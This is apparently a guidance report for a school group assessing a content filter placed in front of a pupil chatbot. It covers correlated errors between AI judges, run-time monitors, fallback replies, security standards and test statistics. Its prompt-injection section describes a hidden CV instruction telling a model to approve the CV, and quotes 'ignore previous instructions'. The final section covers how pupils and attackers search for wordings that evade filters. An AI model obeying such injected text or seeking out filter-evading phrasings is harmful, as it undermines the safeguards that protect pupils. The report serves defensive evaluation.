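More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same tendency with another measure. Replacing a weak filter with a strong one will probably lower its overall miss rate, but the remaining misses may overlap more with the developer's.

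The school can't put these percentages directly into its formula. Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A filter can miss a harmful message only by letting it through, so the school needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same message. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes a little closer by comparing the size and direction of errors on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. However, forecasting is very different from screening messages, and a surprising event will lead all forecasters to make errors.

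Some messages are also hard to judge. A threat that looks like a joke between friends could fool two unrelated filters and a teacher. Software engineers have known for decades that when some inputs are harder than others, programs written by separate teams can fail together even if they share no code. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protective systems of the Large Hadron Collider, similarly concludes that different designs can support independence but do not guarantee it.

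### Two AI judges compared with rules and a judge

The measurements closest to the school's situation come from research on AI agents. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checkers that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One checker was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four were language models acting as judges.

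| Pair of checkers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each AI judge missed about half of what the other missed. If the school's two safeguards behaved like the two judges, about 2.5 harmful messages a day would get past both. The fixed rules had a higher miss rate than either judge, but they added far more protection because they missed different actions from the judges.

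Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges in the table equal about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules combined with a judge equal about two. The school's two safeguards would equal about 1.4 if the filter missed 40% of what the developer's safeguards missed.

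Using a judge from a different vendor did little to reduce shared errors. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its errors overlapped with those of other vendors' judges about as much as errors overlapped among judges from a single vendor. Choosing a filter company other than the chatbot's developer is therefore not enough reason for a school to expect the two systems' errors to be independent.

Fixed rules are weak against unfamiliar cases. Yang's rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing. Adding a pack of cloud rules improved the score of the rules alone, but it didn't improve any combination of rules and three judges, because the judges had already caught every action that mattered. A list of patterns would probably do worse at the school than in Yang's test, because pupils' threats are less predictable than dangerous computer commands.

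The result also depends on what counts as a catch. One judge often answered "review", which passes the decision to a human. That judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The school faces the same choice about its alerts. An alert sent to a member of staff at 11 p.m. but not read until morning hasn't stopped anything, unless the chatbot holds back its answer in the meantime.

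Yang's test has limits that matter to a buyer. It included no attacker who adapted to the checkers, and its test actions came from the same project as the rules. On another team's collection of actions, every checker missed most of the dangerous ones, and the rules were only about halfway to independence from the judges. Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges in the main test but does not claim to have proved independence.

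Even a good result can go out of date without the buyer noticing. Yang sent 112 batches to one of the judges, and for 50 of them the vendor's service answered with a different model version from the one requested. If a filter company's supplier swaps models like this, two safeguards that used to fail on different messages may start to fail on the same ones.

The school needs to know what share of the developer's misses the filter also misses, which someone has to measure by testing the two products together. Until then, the school would do best to follow Primatech's rule for safeguards with a common cause, crediting only one of them and planning for five harmful messages a day instead of the 0.5 calculated by multiplication.

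### Simple monitors for complex functions

The fixed rules in Yang's test helped because they worked so differently from the judges. Safety engineers go further and let a simple device overrule a complex one. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this arrangement, in which safety functions without AI keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It also covers using AI inside a safety function and using AI to design safety functions.

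Suppose a neural network controls the heating of a chemical reactor to save energy, and a separate thermometer and relay cut off the heat at 180°C. The relay works without any information about how the network reaches its decisions. Engineers can test the relay thoroughly and calculate how often it will fail, which they can't do for the network. Even if the network is wrong in ways nobody foresaw, the reactor will stay below the limit as long as the relay works.

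ISO/IEC is turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. It says the series will also consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The work is unfinished. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024 and closed voting on a committee draft of the examples part on 11 April 2026. A filter company that advertises conformity with TS 22440 today is probably referring to a draft.

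Aviation has a more developed version. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which has the number F3269-21, comes from a standards organisation whose practice is for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully in advance. It calls the method "run-time assurance". For a drone whose neural network chooses the route, it could work like this:

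1. The network flies the drone.
2. A safety monitor tracks the drone's position and speed and compares them with a boundary, such as the edge of the permitted airspace.
3. If the drone gets too close to the boundary, the monitor disengages the network.
4. A simpler recovery function takes over and brings the drone to a hover.

The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the drone needs 40 metres to brake. The drone covers 10 metres before braking begins, so the monitor must start reacting at least 50 metres from the boundary. Acting much earlier would interrupt harmless flights.

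ASTM has requirements for finding the safe boundaries and identifying which dangers the arrangement covers. The monitor and the other protective components must also meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets for them. The main attraction of the method is that the network doesn't have to meet that level.

### What a safe state would be in a conversation

A monitor suits the reactor and the drone because engineers can say exactly what "safe" means for each. The reactor is safe with the heat off, and the drone is safe when it hovers inside its boundary. The IEC requires plant designers to define such a safe state for every automatic safety function, and to specify how fast the function must reach it and how often it may trip without cause.

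No instrument measures harm in an open-ended conversation the way a thermometer measures temperature. The same explanation of how poisons work can help one pupil write a chemistry essay and another plan a poisoning. A classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, but the score is a learned model's estimate of what the text means. A monitor that relies on this score is nearly as hard to verify as the chatbot, so it loses the main advantage of a simple monitor.

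Choosing the fallback reply is also difficult. A refusal works fairly well when a pupil asks for help hurting a classmate, but a bare refusal could be among the worst replies to a pupil who writes about wanting to die. The school therefore needs a different fallback for each kind of danger, written in advance by people who know the pupils.

| Danger | Possible fallback | What can still go wrong |
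|---|---|---|
| A request to hurt a classmate | Withhold the answer and alert staff | The pupil finds the answer elsewhere |
| A message about self-harm | Show a prepared message with a helpline and a named adult, and alert staff | Nobody responds in time |
| An agent about to email an outsider | Leave the email unsent as a draft | An urgent message does not go out |
| A request to write graded coursework | Offer hints | The pupil puts the hints together into an essay |

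The email case is most like the drone case, because a fixed rule can check the recipient and an unsent draft rarely hurts anyone. The school can give such rules nearly full credit as separate safeguards if every email must pass through them and the chatbot cannot edit them. The same applies to limits on which tools the chatbot may use or which files it may open.

Timing matters as much for a chatbot's replies as it does for the drone. Many chatbots display a reply word by word while the model is still writing it. If the filter checks only the finished reply, the pupil may already have read the harmful part, and a recovery function cannot undo that. The school can have the gateway hold each reply until the check is complete, but pupils will then wait a few seconds longer for their answers.

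IEC also warns that individually safe states can create a new hazard when they occur at the same time. For example, several parts of a plant can overload a shared flare if they all release pressure into it at once. Similarly, handing a worrying conversation to a member of staff is a sensible fallback for one pupil, but if forty pupils need it on the evening before an exam and one person is on duty, most will wait. The school therefore has to decide in advance who takes over when that person can't keep up.

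## Choosing security and management controls for the layer

Before the school group switches its filter on, someone has to decide what the chatbot may access, who may change the filter and who keeps the logs. Government agencies and standards bodies publish lists of such controls, and a vendor will probably cite at least one of them in its brochure. Most of the lists mention filtering in some form, but none of the clauses discussed below sets a maximum miss rate.

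### Prompt injection as a residual risk

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been unusually frank about what a filter can't do. In a December 2025 post on its blog, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type part of a command into the "name" box and make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text apart so that the database never treats the text as a command.

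Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The school's instructions, the pupil's question and any web page the chatbot opens all reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line. Developers try to detect such lines, train models to put the operator's instructions first, or mark which text is only data. David C thinks all of these methods try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

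He therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. He argues that engineers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but can only make the trick less likely and less damaging in a language model. The people responsible for a system should accept the residual risk that remains after every precaution, because no "product or appliance" can fully remove it. If they can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also warns buyers about any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

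Suppose the school's filter catches 90% of injection attempts, and an attacker sends 20 emails, each worded differently. If the filter catches or misses each email independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A real attacker may do better by learning from the failures, or worse if someone notices the first few emails and blocks the sender.

Designers should therefore assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and limit what it can do when that happens. David C recommends a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Suppose the school's chatbot can read email, look up class lists and send messages. Under this rule, it loses access to the class lists and the sending tool while it reads an email from a stranger. Hidden instructions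 in the email may still fool the model, but it can't use either one.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm that uses an AI agent to run its payroll. Salaries and bank details stay inside a secure hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference numbers. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. According to Terminal 3, this setup eliminates the risk of the agent leaking the data. The agent could presumably still make a mistake below the ceiling.

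Limits like these block some useful actions. For example, a chatbot that can't send email after reading one can't reply to a parent's email. The limits also don't prevent abuse of the actions they permit. A chatbot that may write only to a pupil's own teachers can still be tricked into sending one of them a false message.

### What that leaves for a filter

David C's argument is about instructions hidden in data, but the school's 50 harmful messages a day are mostly a different problem. When a pupil openly asks for help hurting a classmate, the harm is in the answer, and removing the chatbot's tools doesn't prevent it. IMDA generally prefers fixed rules in the system to safeguards that depend on a model's judgement, but it makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules. Its example is harmful content, where it thinks model-based safeguards can be the most effective.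 The filter is one of the school's main defences against these open requests, along with the chatbot's own safety training.

The filter is less useful against prompt injection, but it can stop some attempts and is still worth paying for. David C supports measures that make attacks harder, such as marking text from outside, but he is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so a run of failed tool calls in the filter's logs may give the school an early warning.

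The layer's checks on actions may be its most valuable part. Microsoft's rule against emailing outsiders is the kind of "deterministic" safeguard David C wants, because it doesn't rely on a language model. A vendor may package such a rule with a classifier that flags suspicious wording. The school should ask which advertised protections are fixed rules on actions, and rely on those to protect anything it can't risk losing.

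A filter built on a language model reads the same untrusted text as the chatbot, so if David C is right, an attacker can confuse it too. The school should therefore give the filter very few permissions. It can read a message and return a verdict without access to the class lists or the password to the school's email.

### Where the standards put the filter

David C links his advice to a standard from ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. ETSI first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The current version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a full European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles run from staff training to the disposal of old models. Under the standard, the school would be a "system operator" and the filter company would be an external provider.

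ETSI defines guardrails in clause 3.1 as predefined constraints or rules that limit an AI system's outputs and behaviour. It mentions them by name in only one provision, 5.2.4-1.1, where it asks developers to document their guardrails, along with things like training data and likely failures. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, and 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on data and inputs when the model is designed. A vendor could use a filter to help meet these provisions, but ETSI doesn't tell a school to screen what pupils type.

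The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which covers how an organisation governs, identifies, measures and manages risk. NIST is now revising the framework. A companion profile on generative AI, from July 2024, is more specific. Its hundreds of suggested actions include content filters, which may use fixed rules or additional models to flag problematic inputs and outputs (Manage 3.2).

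NIST also has a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is writing "overlays" that adapt it to AI. The only one available in outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will break down. The proposed controls include SI-10 (input validation), which usually means checking that an entry has the right form, such as a date in a date field, and SI-15 (output filtering), which means checking that a program returns the sort of content its operator expects. These would give a school less protection than their names suggest, because a conversation with a twelve-year-old has no fixed form to check against.

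NIST plans separate volumes on generative AI and on agents, and hopes to finish the whole series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was renamed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It lists no draft later than the January outline, so a vendor who claims to follow NIST's overlay for chatbots is citing a document that NIST has not finished. The same caution applies to the agency's Cyber AI Profile, which National Law Review described as a preliminary draft when it appeared in December 2025.

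ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its 38 controls don't include a filter, but they do include setting criteria for testing AI systems (A.6.2.4), monitoring them in operation (A.6.2.6), deciding when to record event logs (A.6.2.8), and making sure suppliers fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI (A.10.3). The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A filter company can get a certificate under this standard, which would concern how the company manages its work.

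IMDA is the most explicit about where the filter fits. Section 1.1.1 lists access controls, guardrails and human approvals as the three controls most relevant to AI agents. Guardrails monitor and constrain the agent before, during or after it acts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. In *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the alliance tells companies that build applications on somebody else's model to focus their independent assessments on input and output validation, the security of the integration and the protection of users (A&A-03).

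*AI Insights*, a short UK government guidance note on prompt attacks updated in March 2026, has the strongest wording. It calls for monitoring all communicated data "without exception" and for examining and sanitising every response before the user gets it. The school's filter does roughly this, but the guidance also calls for regular security audits, staff training and automated tests.

### Making a voluntary standard binding

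None of these documents binds the school by itself. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the overlay suggestions as they like, although US federal agencies must use the underlying SP 800-53 catalogue for their own systems. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as guidance with recommended measures.

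A company has to comply with ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, only if it claims to or if a contract requires it, although many provisions use the word "shall", which makes the standard look more like law. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. The Estonian standards body's catalogue page, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind it. Following the standard is useful for security, but a vendor shouldn't present this as proof that it complies with the EU AI Act.

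The school can make any of these provisions binding by writing it into the contract with the filter company. It first needs to check whether each provision uses "shall", which ETSI reserves for requirements, or "should", which marks a recommendation. Several of the provisions that matter most to a buyer are recommendations, so a contract that demands only "conformity with EN 304 223" would, for example, leave the company free to skip independent testing. The contract should name the recommendations the school cares about and require the company to follow them.

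### No accuracy level, and independence only for testers

| Document | Binding by itself? | Input and output filtering | Accuracy level for a filter | Who should be independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC blog post | No | Detecting malicious input, with warnings | None | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Guardrails and input checks | None | Security testers, as a recommendation |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | No | Content filters, in the profile | None | Assessors, or internal experts from outside the development team |
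| NIST overlay outline | No | Both, for predictive AI | None | Assessors, through the baseline it builds on |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Neither by name | None; the organisation sets its own criteria | Internal auditors |
| IMDA framework | No | Guardrails and input validation | None | Nobody |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | No | Both | None in the audit controls | Assessors, every year |

Most buyers would reject a filter that misses 40% of harmful messages, but its maker could still document that figure, test each new version, keep good logs and satisfy nearly everything in the table.

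Some clauses come close to an accuracy requirement. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that companies track reductions in false positives and false negatives when they fix problems an audit has found (A&A-06). It sets no target, so a company could cut its miss rate from 60% to 50% and report progress. Under NIST's control on quality metrics, SA-15(01), a buyer requires the developer to define quality measures at the start and later show evidence of meeting them. The school can cite this control when it asks for a limit on the miss rate, but it has to choose the limit itself.

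NIST seems to be moving further from a common performance figure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft on how organisations can build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This is reasonable, because a 10% miss rate might be tolerable for homework requests but unacceptable for messages about suicide, and a standard that covers banks, factories and schools can't easily set one figure for all of them. A regulator with a narrower subject can, as China did with the limits in its refusal test for chatbots. Until someone does the same for schools, a buyer will learn very little from a vendor's list of standards about how much the filter catches.

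The independence clauses apply to the people who test a system. ETSI's provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for an independent assessment at least once a year (A&A-02), but its guidelines require independence only from the teams that develop and operate the system, so another department of the same company might qualify.

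None of these clauses requires a deployer to get its filter from a company other than the chatbot's developer. ETSI and IMDA treat an outside supplier mainly as a source of risk. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-7 requires an organisation that works with an external provider to investigate that provider first. IMDA lists reliance on agents from external parties among the factors that make harm more likely, because the organisation may have less visibility and control. In one of its case studies, the drug company MSD by default confines AI agents in other companies' software to that software.

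Security engineers have good grounds for this, because a filter company that reads 100,000 pupils' messages a day is an attractive target and every extra supplier gives an attacker another way in. The case for an outside layer rests on incentives, which cybersecurity standards barely address. A school can reasonably buy an outside filter because of those incentives, but it will have to justify the choice itself.

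### A control list for the school

| Control | What the school does | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the chatbot and the filter only the tools and data that each one needs | ETSI 5.1.2-6; IMDA 2.1.2 |
| Logging | Records verdicts, tool calls, changes to settings and software versions | ETSI 5.4.2-1; IMDA 2.3.3 |
| Update control | Gets notice of updates and retests after major ones | ETSI 5.4.1-2; NIST CM-03 |
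| Filter outage | Decides beforehand what stops, and rehearses it | ETSI 5.2.2-5; NIST SI-17 |
| Human escalation | Names who acts on each kind of alert, and checks that they read them | ETSI 5.1.4-3; IMDA 2.2.2 |
| Supplier exit | Takes its rules and test messages with it, and has the supplier delete the rest | ETSI 5.5.1-2; ISO/IEC 42001 A.10.3 |

**Least privilege** is easy to get wrong even when the rule is simple to write, so it needs a test. In a case study in IMDA's framework, Knovel, a Singapore consultancy, tested an AI system at the property company City Developments Limited by logging in through seven accounts with different access rights. The testers asked increasingly indirect questions about parts of the business that each account wasn't supposed to reach, and compared the answers with those an authorised account received. The school could run a similar test by logging in as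 a Year 8 pupil and asking indirectly for another pupil's marks.

**Logging** brings security and privacy into conflict. David C suggests that operators may need to log the model's full input and output, and IMDA wants logs that nobody can delete, but data-protection law favours keeping as little as possible. A workable compromise is to keep the time, category, verdict and software version of every check for a year or so, and the full text only of messages that staff have to follow up. The version matters because Yang found a vendor's service answering with a different model from the one requested. Without a record of the version, the school couldn't connect a sudden rise in missed threats with an update.

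**Update control** has to cover two suppliers. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and it requires operators to tell users before updating a model. According to *AI Insights*, guardrails and tests rarely transfer fully from one model version to the next, so the filter may need a new test even when only the chatbot has changed. IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk. For example, the school could let the filter company correct a misspelt word in a list without asking, but require two weeks' notice before it replaces the classifier.

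The documents leave the main decision about a **filter outage** to the school. Under NIST's control SI-17, an organisation specifies what should happen when particular failures occur. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when the approval system fails, such as when no supervisor can be reached. That default suits tools well, so the chatbot should not send email while the filter is down.

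It is harder to decide whether pupils should be able to keep talking to the chatbot when the filter fails. Suppose they use it evenly over ten hours a day. An hour without the filter would let about five harmful messages reach the chatbot unscreened, though the developer's own safeguards would still refuse most of them. Shutting the chatbot for that hour would interrupt about 10,000 messages. A school could defend either decision. But if the chatbot stays open whenever the filter fails, pupils have a reason to make it fail, perhaps by flooding it with very long messages. It would help to let the chatbot run for only ten minutes without the filter, then close it until the filter is back. ETSI requires operators to test their recovery plans, so the school should test this one on a quiet afternoon.

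**Human escalation** can decay unnoticed. IMDA recommends measuring how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take, since very few reversals or very quick decisions may mean that they are approving everything unread. About 96% of the school filter's blocks are false alarms, so staff who review a fair sample should overturn nearly all of them. If they overturn only 20%, they are probably not reading the messages, or the filter is much more accurate than its maker claimed.

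**Supplier exit** receives the least guidance from the standards. ETSI's provision 5.5.1-2 requires secure deletion of data and configuration details when an operator retires a system, but the school will want a copy of its configuration before the deletion, including the list of permitted email recipients. The old thresholds probably won't work in the new filter, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. If the new contract starts a month before the old one ends, the school can run the same test messages through both filters and adjust the new one before any pupil depends on it.

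## Measuring whether the layer works

None of those standards limits how many harmful messages a filter may miss, so the school group has to set its own limit and test whether the filter stays within it. The test has six steps:

1. Write down what the filter should block.
2. Collect harmful and harmless messages like the ones pupils send.
3. Have at least two people label each message.
4. Run the messages through the filter and count misses and false alarms for each type of harm and each language.
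5. Choose the threshold, which is the score above which the filter blocks a message.
6. Test again after every change to the filter or the chatbot.

### The policy and the test messages

The rule "Block violence" is too vague to test, because one teacher would apply it to an essay on lynching and another wouldn't. "Block requests for help in injuring a real person, but allow questions about violence in history, fiction and the news" is clear enough to test. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, advises developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to turn general usage rules into specific requirements like this one and to state which attackers they have in mind. A school might name curious twelve-year-olds and a few determined sixteen-year-olds.

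Staff can take harmful messages from past incidents, with the names removed, and write others in the way pupils talk. Generating messages with a language model is faster but may skew the results. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general language models using 1,100 harmful prompts, 380 of them generated by a model derived from one by the French company Mistral. A small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any competitor. When a different model paraphrased the generated prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Waibl and colleagues suspect that the small model had been responding to the writing style of its own model family. The school should therefore avoid generating its test messages with a model related to the one inside its filter.

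The harmless test messages need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. Waibl and colleagues used clearly harmless everyday requests, and most systems wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) included harmless messages that people had written to look dangerous, and six general models wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless items on average. The two studies also tested different models, but the choice of messages probably explains much of the gap. A vendor can get a low false-alarm rate just by testing on easy messages. The school would do better to test on a random sample of real homework questions, plus a separate set of difficult ones about war, medicine and crime novels.

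### Labelling the messages

Two members of staff should label each message separately, without discussing it first. Their raw agreement can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers agree on 90% of the messages. If each calls half the messages harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.8, which is good. If each calls only 10% harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is 0.44 and the policy probably needs rewriting.

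Hu checked labels by having two AI models from different companies relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels was high (κ = 0.89 and 0.87), but AI models can share mistakes, so a school shouldn't rely on them alone for children's messages.

If the school drops disputed messages, the test becomes easier than real use, where the filter will have to classify such messages every day. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content, which gives clean labels but probably overstates every filter's performance. The school could keep the disputed messages and report their results separately.

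Wrong labels also distort the results. If 5 of 100 "harmful" test messages are actually harmless, a perfect filter will appear to miss 5%. A vendor that claims a 2% miss rate should be able to explain how it checked its labels.

### Separate results for each harm and language

An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness in one category. In Waibl and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 89.5% of all harmful prompts but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. When it checked the chatbot's replies as well as the prompts, it detected 95.2% of the self-harm cases. A school that worries most about self-harm should test the checks on both prompts and replies, and report self-harm results separately.

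It should also test each language that pupils use. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of filters in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which examined models' own refusals rather than separate filters in 10 languages, 22 of 61 model set-ups were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text.

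False alarms can vary by language too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of a multilingual filter, describes how such filters can learn to give text a higher danger score merely because it isn't in the Latin alphabet. The filter might then block ordinary homework questions from a pupil who writes in Arabic. To detect this, the school has to test the filter on harmless messages in every language.

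*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai post about chatbots for asylum seekers, describes a test design that a school could copy. The testers wrote 30 scenarios in English and used the same 30 in Farsi after a person checked the translations. Because the content is the same, a difference in results is more likely to come from the language.

### Why most alarms are false

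The school's filter catches 45 of the 50 harmful messages sent each day but also blocks about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the messages it blocks are harmful.

This follows from how rare harmful messages are. If h is the share of all messages that are harmful, c is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

Share of blocked messages that are harmful = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

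At the school, h is 0.0005, c is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so the filter would be right in 4.3% of its blocks. Many published tests use about as many harmful messages as harmless ones. With h at 0.5, the same filter would be right in 99% of its blocks. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% figure even though the filter would raise 1,000 false alarms a day at the school.

Accuracy, the share of all messages the filter judges correctly, is even less useful here. The filter judges about 99% of the school's messages correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would score 99.95%.

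If the filter still caught 45 harmful messages, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, or one in 2,200 harmless messages, for half of its blocks to be correct. Very few products have a published test large enough to show a rate that low.

### Choosing a threshold and paying for review

Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more harmful messages, but it also blocks more homework messages. The table gives three possible settings for the school's filter, with invented error rates for the strict and lenient ones. Its figures are based on the assumption that staff review every blocked message, that each message takes one minute to review, and that staff time costs £20 an hour.

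| Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful messages missed a day | Harmless messages blocked a day | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 3% | 2.5 | About 3,000 | 51 hours, £1,015 |
| Current | 10% | 1% | 5 | About 1,000 | 17 hours, £350 |
| Lenient | 20% | 0.2% | 10 | About 200 | 4 hours, £80 |

Reviewing every alarm at the current setting would cost about £66,000 over 190 school days. Moving from the lenient setting to the current one costs about £54 in review time for each extra harmful message caught, compared with about £267 for moving from current to strict. If staff review only the roughly 105 daily alerts about threats and self-harm, review at the current setting would cost about £35 a day.

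The money leaves out the pupils whose questions the filter blocks. Hu weighs the two errors with a formula:

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

R is the average loss per message, π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates, and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. For the school, the strict setting has the lowest average loss if λ is above about 800, the lenient setting has the lowest if λ is below about 160, and the current setting is best in between.

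People will disagree about λ, and it should differ between harms. Missing a message about suicide could easily be worse than interrupting 800 homework sessions, but missing a request to write an essay is not. The school should therefore ask whether the filter allows a separate threshold for each category.

Sometimes the threshold is a choice between two settings. Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts messages into safe, unsafe and controversial. Waibl and colleagues report that its larger version detected 94.9% of harmful prompts when they counted "controversial" as harmful, and 82.3% when they didn't. The stricter setting produced no false alarms among their 300 harmless prompts, but those prompts contained nothing controversial. It would probably produce more false alarms in a school, where students may ask harmless questions about controversial subjects.

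A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a message has a 90% chance of being harmful. Hu found that all six general models in the main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number chosen from labelled examples, cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing which messages the models flagged. The correction came from a test set in which half the items were harmful, so the school would have to redo it for messages that are almost all harmless.

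Confidence can still help decide which items a person should read. Hu sent a reviewer the half of the items on which a model was least confident. The error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Half of the school's traffic would be 50,000 messages a day, so the school could use this method only for a narrow band of scores near the threshold.

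The school should choose the threshold on one set of messages and measure the error rates on another. If it uses the same set for both, the threshold will fit the quirks of those messages and the error rates will look lower than they really are.

### How many messages a test needs

Suppose the filter catches every harmful message in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the test might have left out the messages it misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

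(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Thirty tests without a miss support a miss rate below about 10%, and 300 support one below 1%.

These numbers apply to each group the school wants to judge. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of four types of harm in each of five languages, it needs 300 messages in each of 20 groups, or 6,000 in total, with no misses. A school can't realistically do this, but it could test the most serious harms thoroughly and accept wider uncertainty about the others.

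Most real filters will miss some harmful messages. If the filter misses 10 of 100, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 5.5% to 17.4%, or roughly three to nine missed messages a day at the school. If it misses 100 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 8.3% and 12%.

The limit also applies to false alarms. Several filters in Waibl and colleagues' test had none in 300 harmless prompts, but the upper end of the researchers' interval is 1.3%, slightly above 3/n because the interval is two-sided. At the school, a rate of 1.3% would mean about 1,300 blocked homework questions a day. A filter with a published false-alarm rate of 0.0% may therefore be no better than the one the school already has.

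The tests must also be representative and independent of one another. Three hundred rewordings of ten threats provide much less evidence than 300 separate threats, because a filter that misses one version of a threat will probably miss others.

The school can measure false alarms by sampling live messages, because nearly every message is harmless, but sampling doesn't work for misses. Of the roughly 99,000 messages that pass the filter each day, only about five are harmful, so a member of staff would have to read about 20,000 to find one. Reports from teachers and parents will reveal some misses, but the school can't calculate a miss rate from them.

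### When people try to get past the filter

The 3/n rule assumes future messages will resemble the test messages. Someone who wants to defeat the filter breaks this assumption by searching for messages it misses. Suppose one wording in 500 gets through. A test with 300 messages could easily include none of these wordings, and the rule would then support a miss rate below 1%. But a pupil who finds one that works will use it every time, so the miss rate for that pupil is 100%.

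Determined attackers can defeat filters and other safeguards. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that the AI Security Institute found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way.

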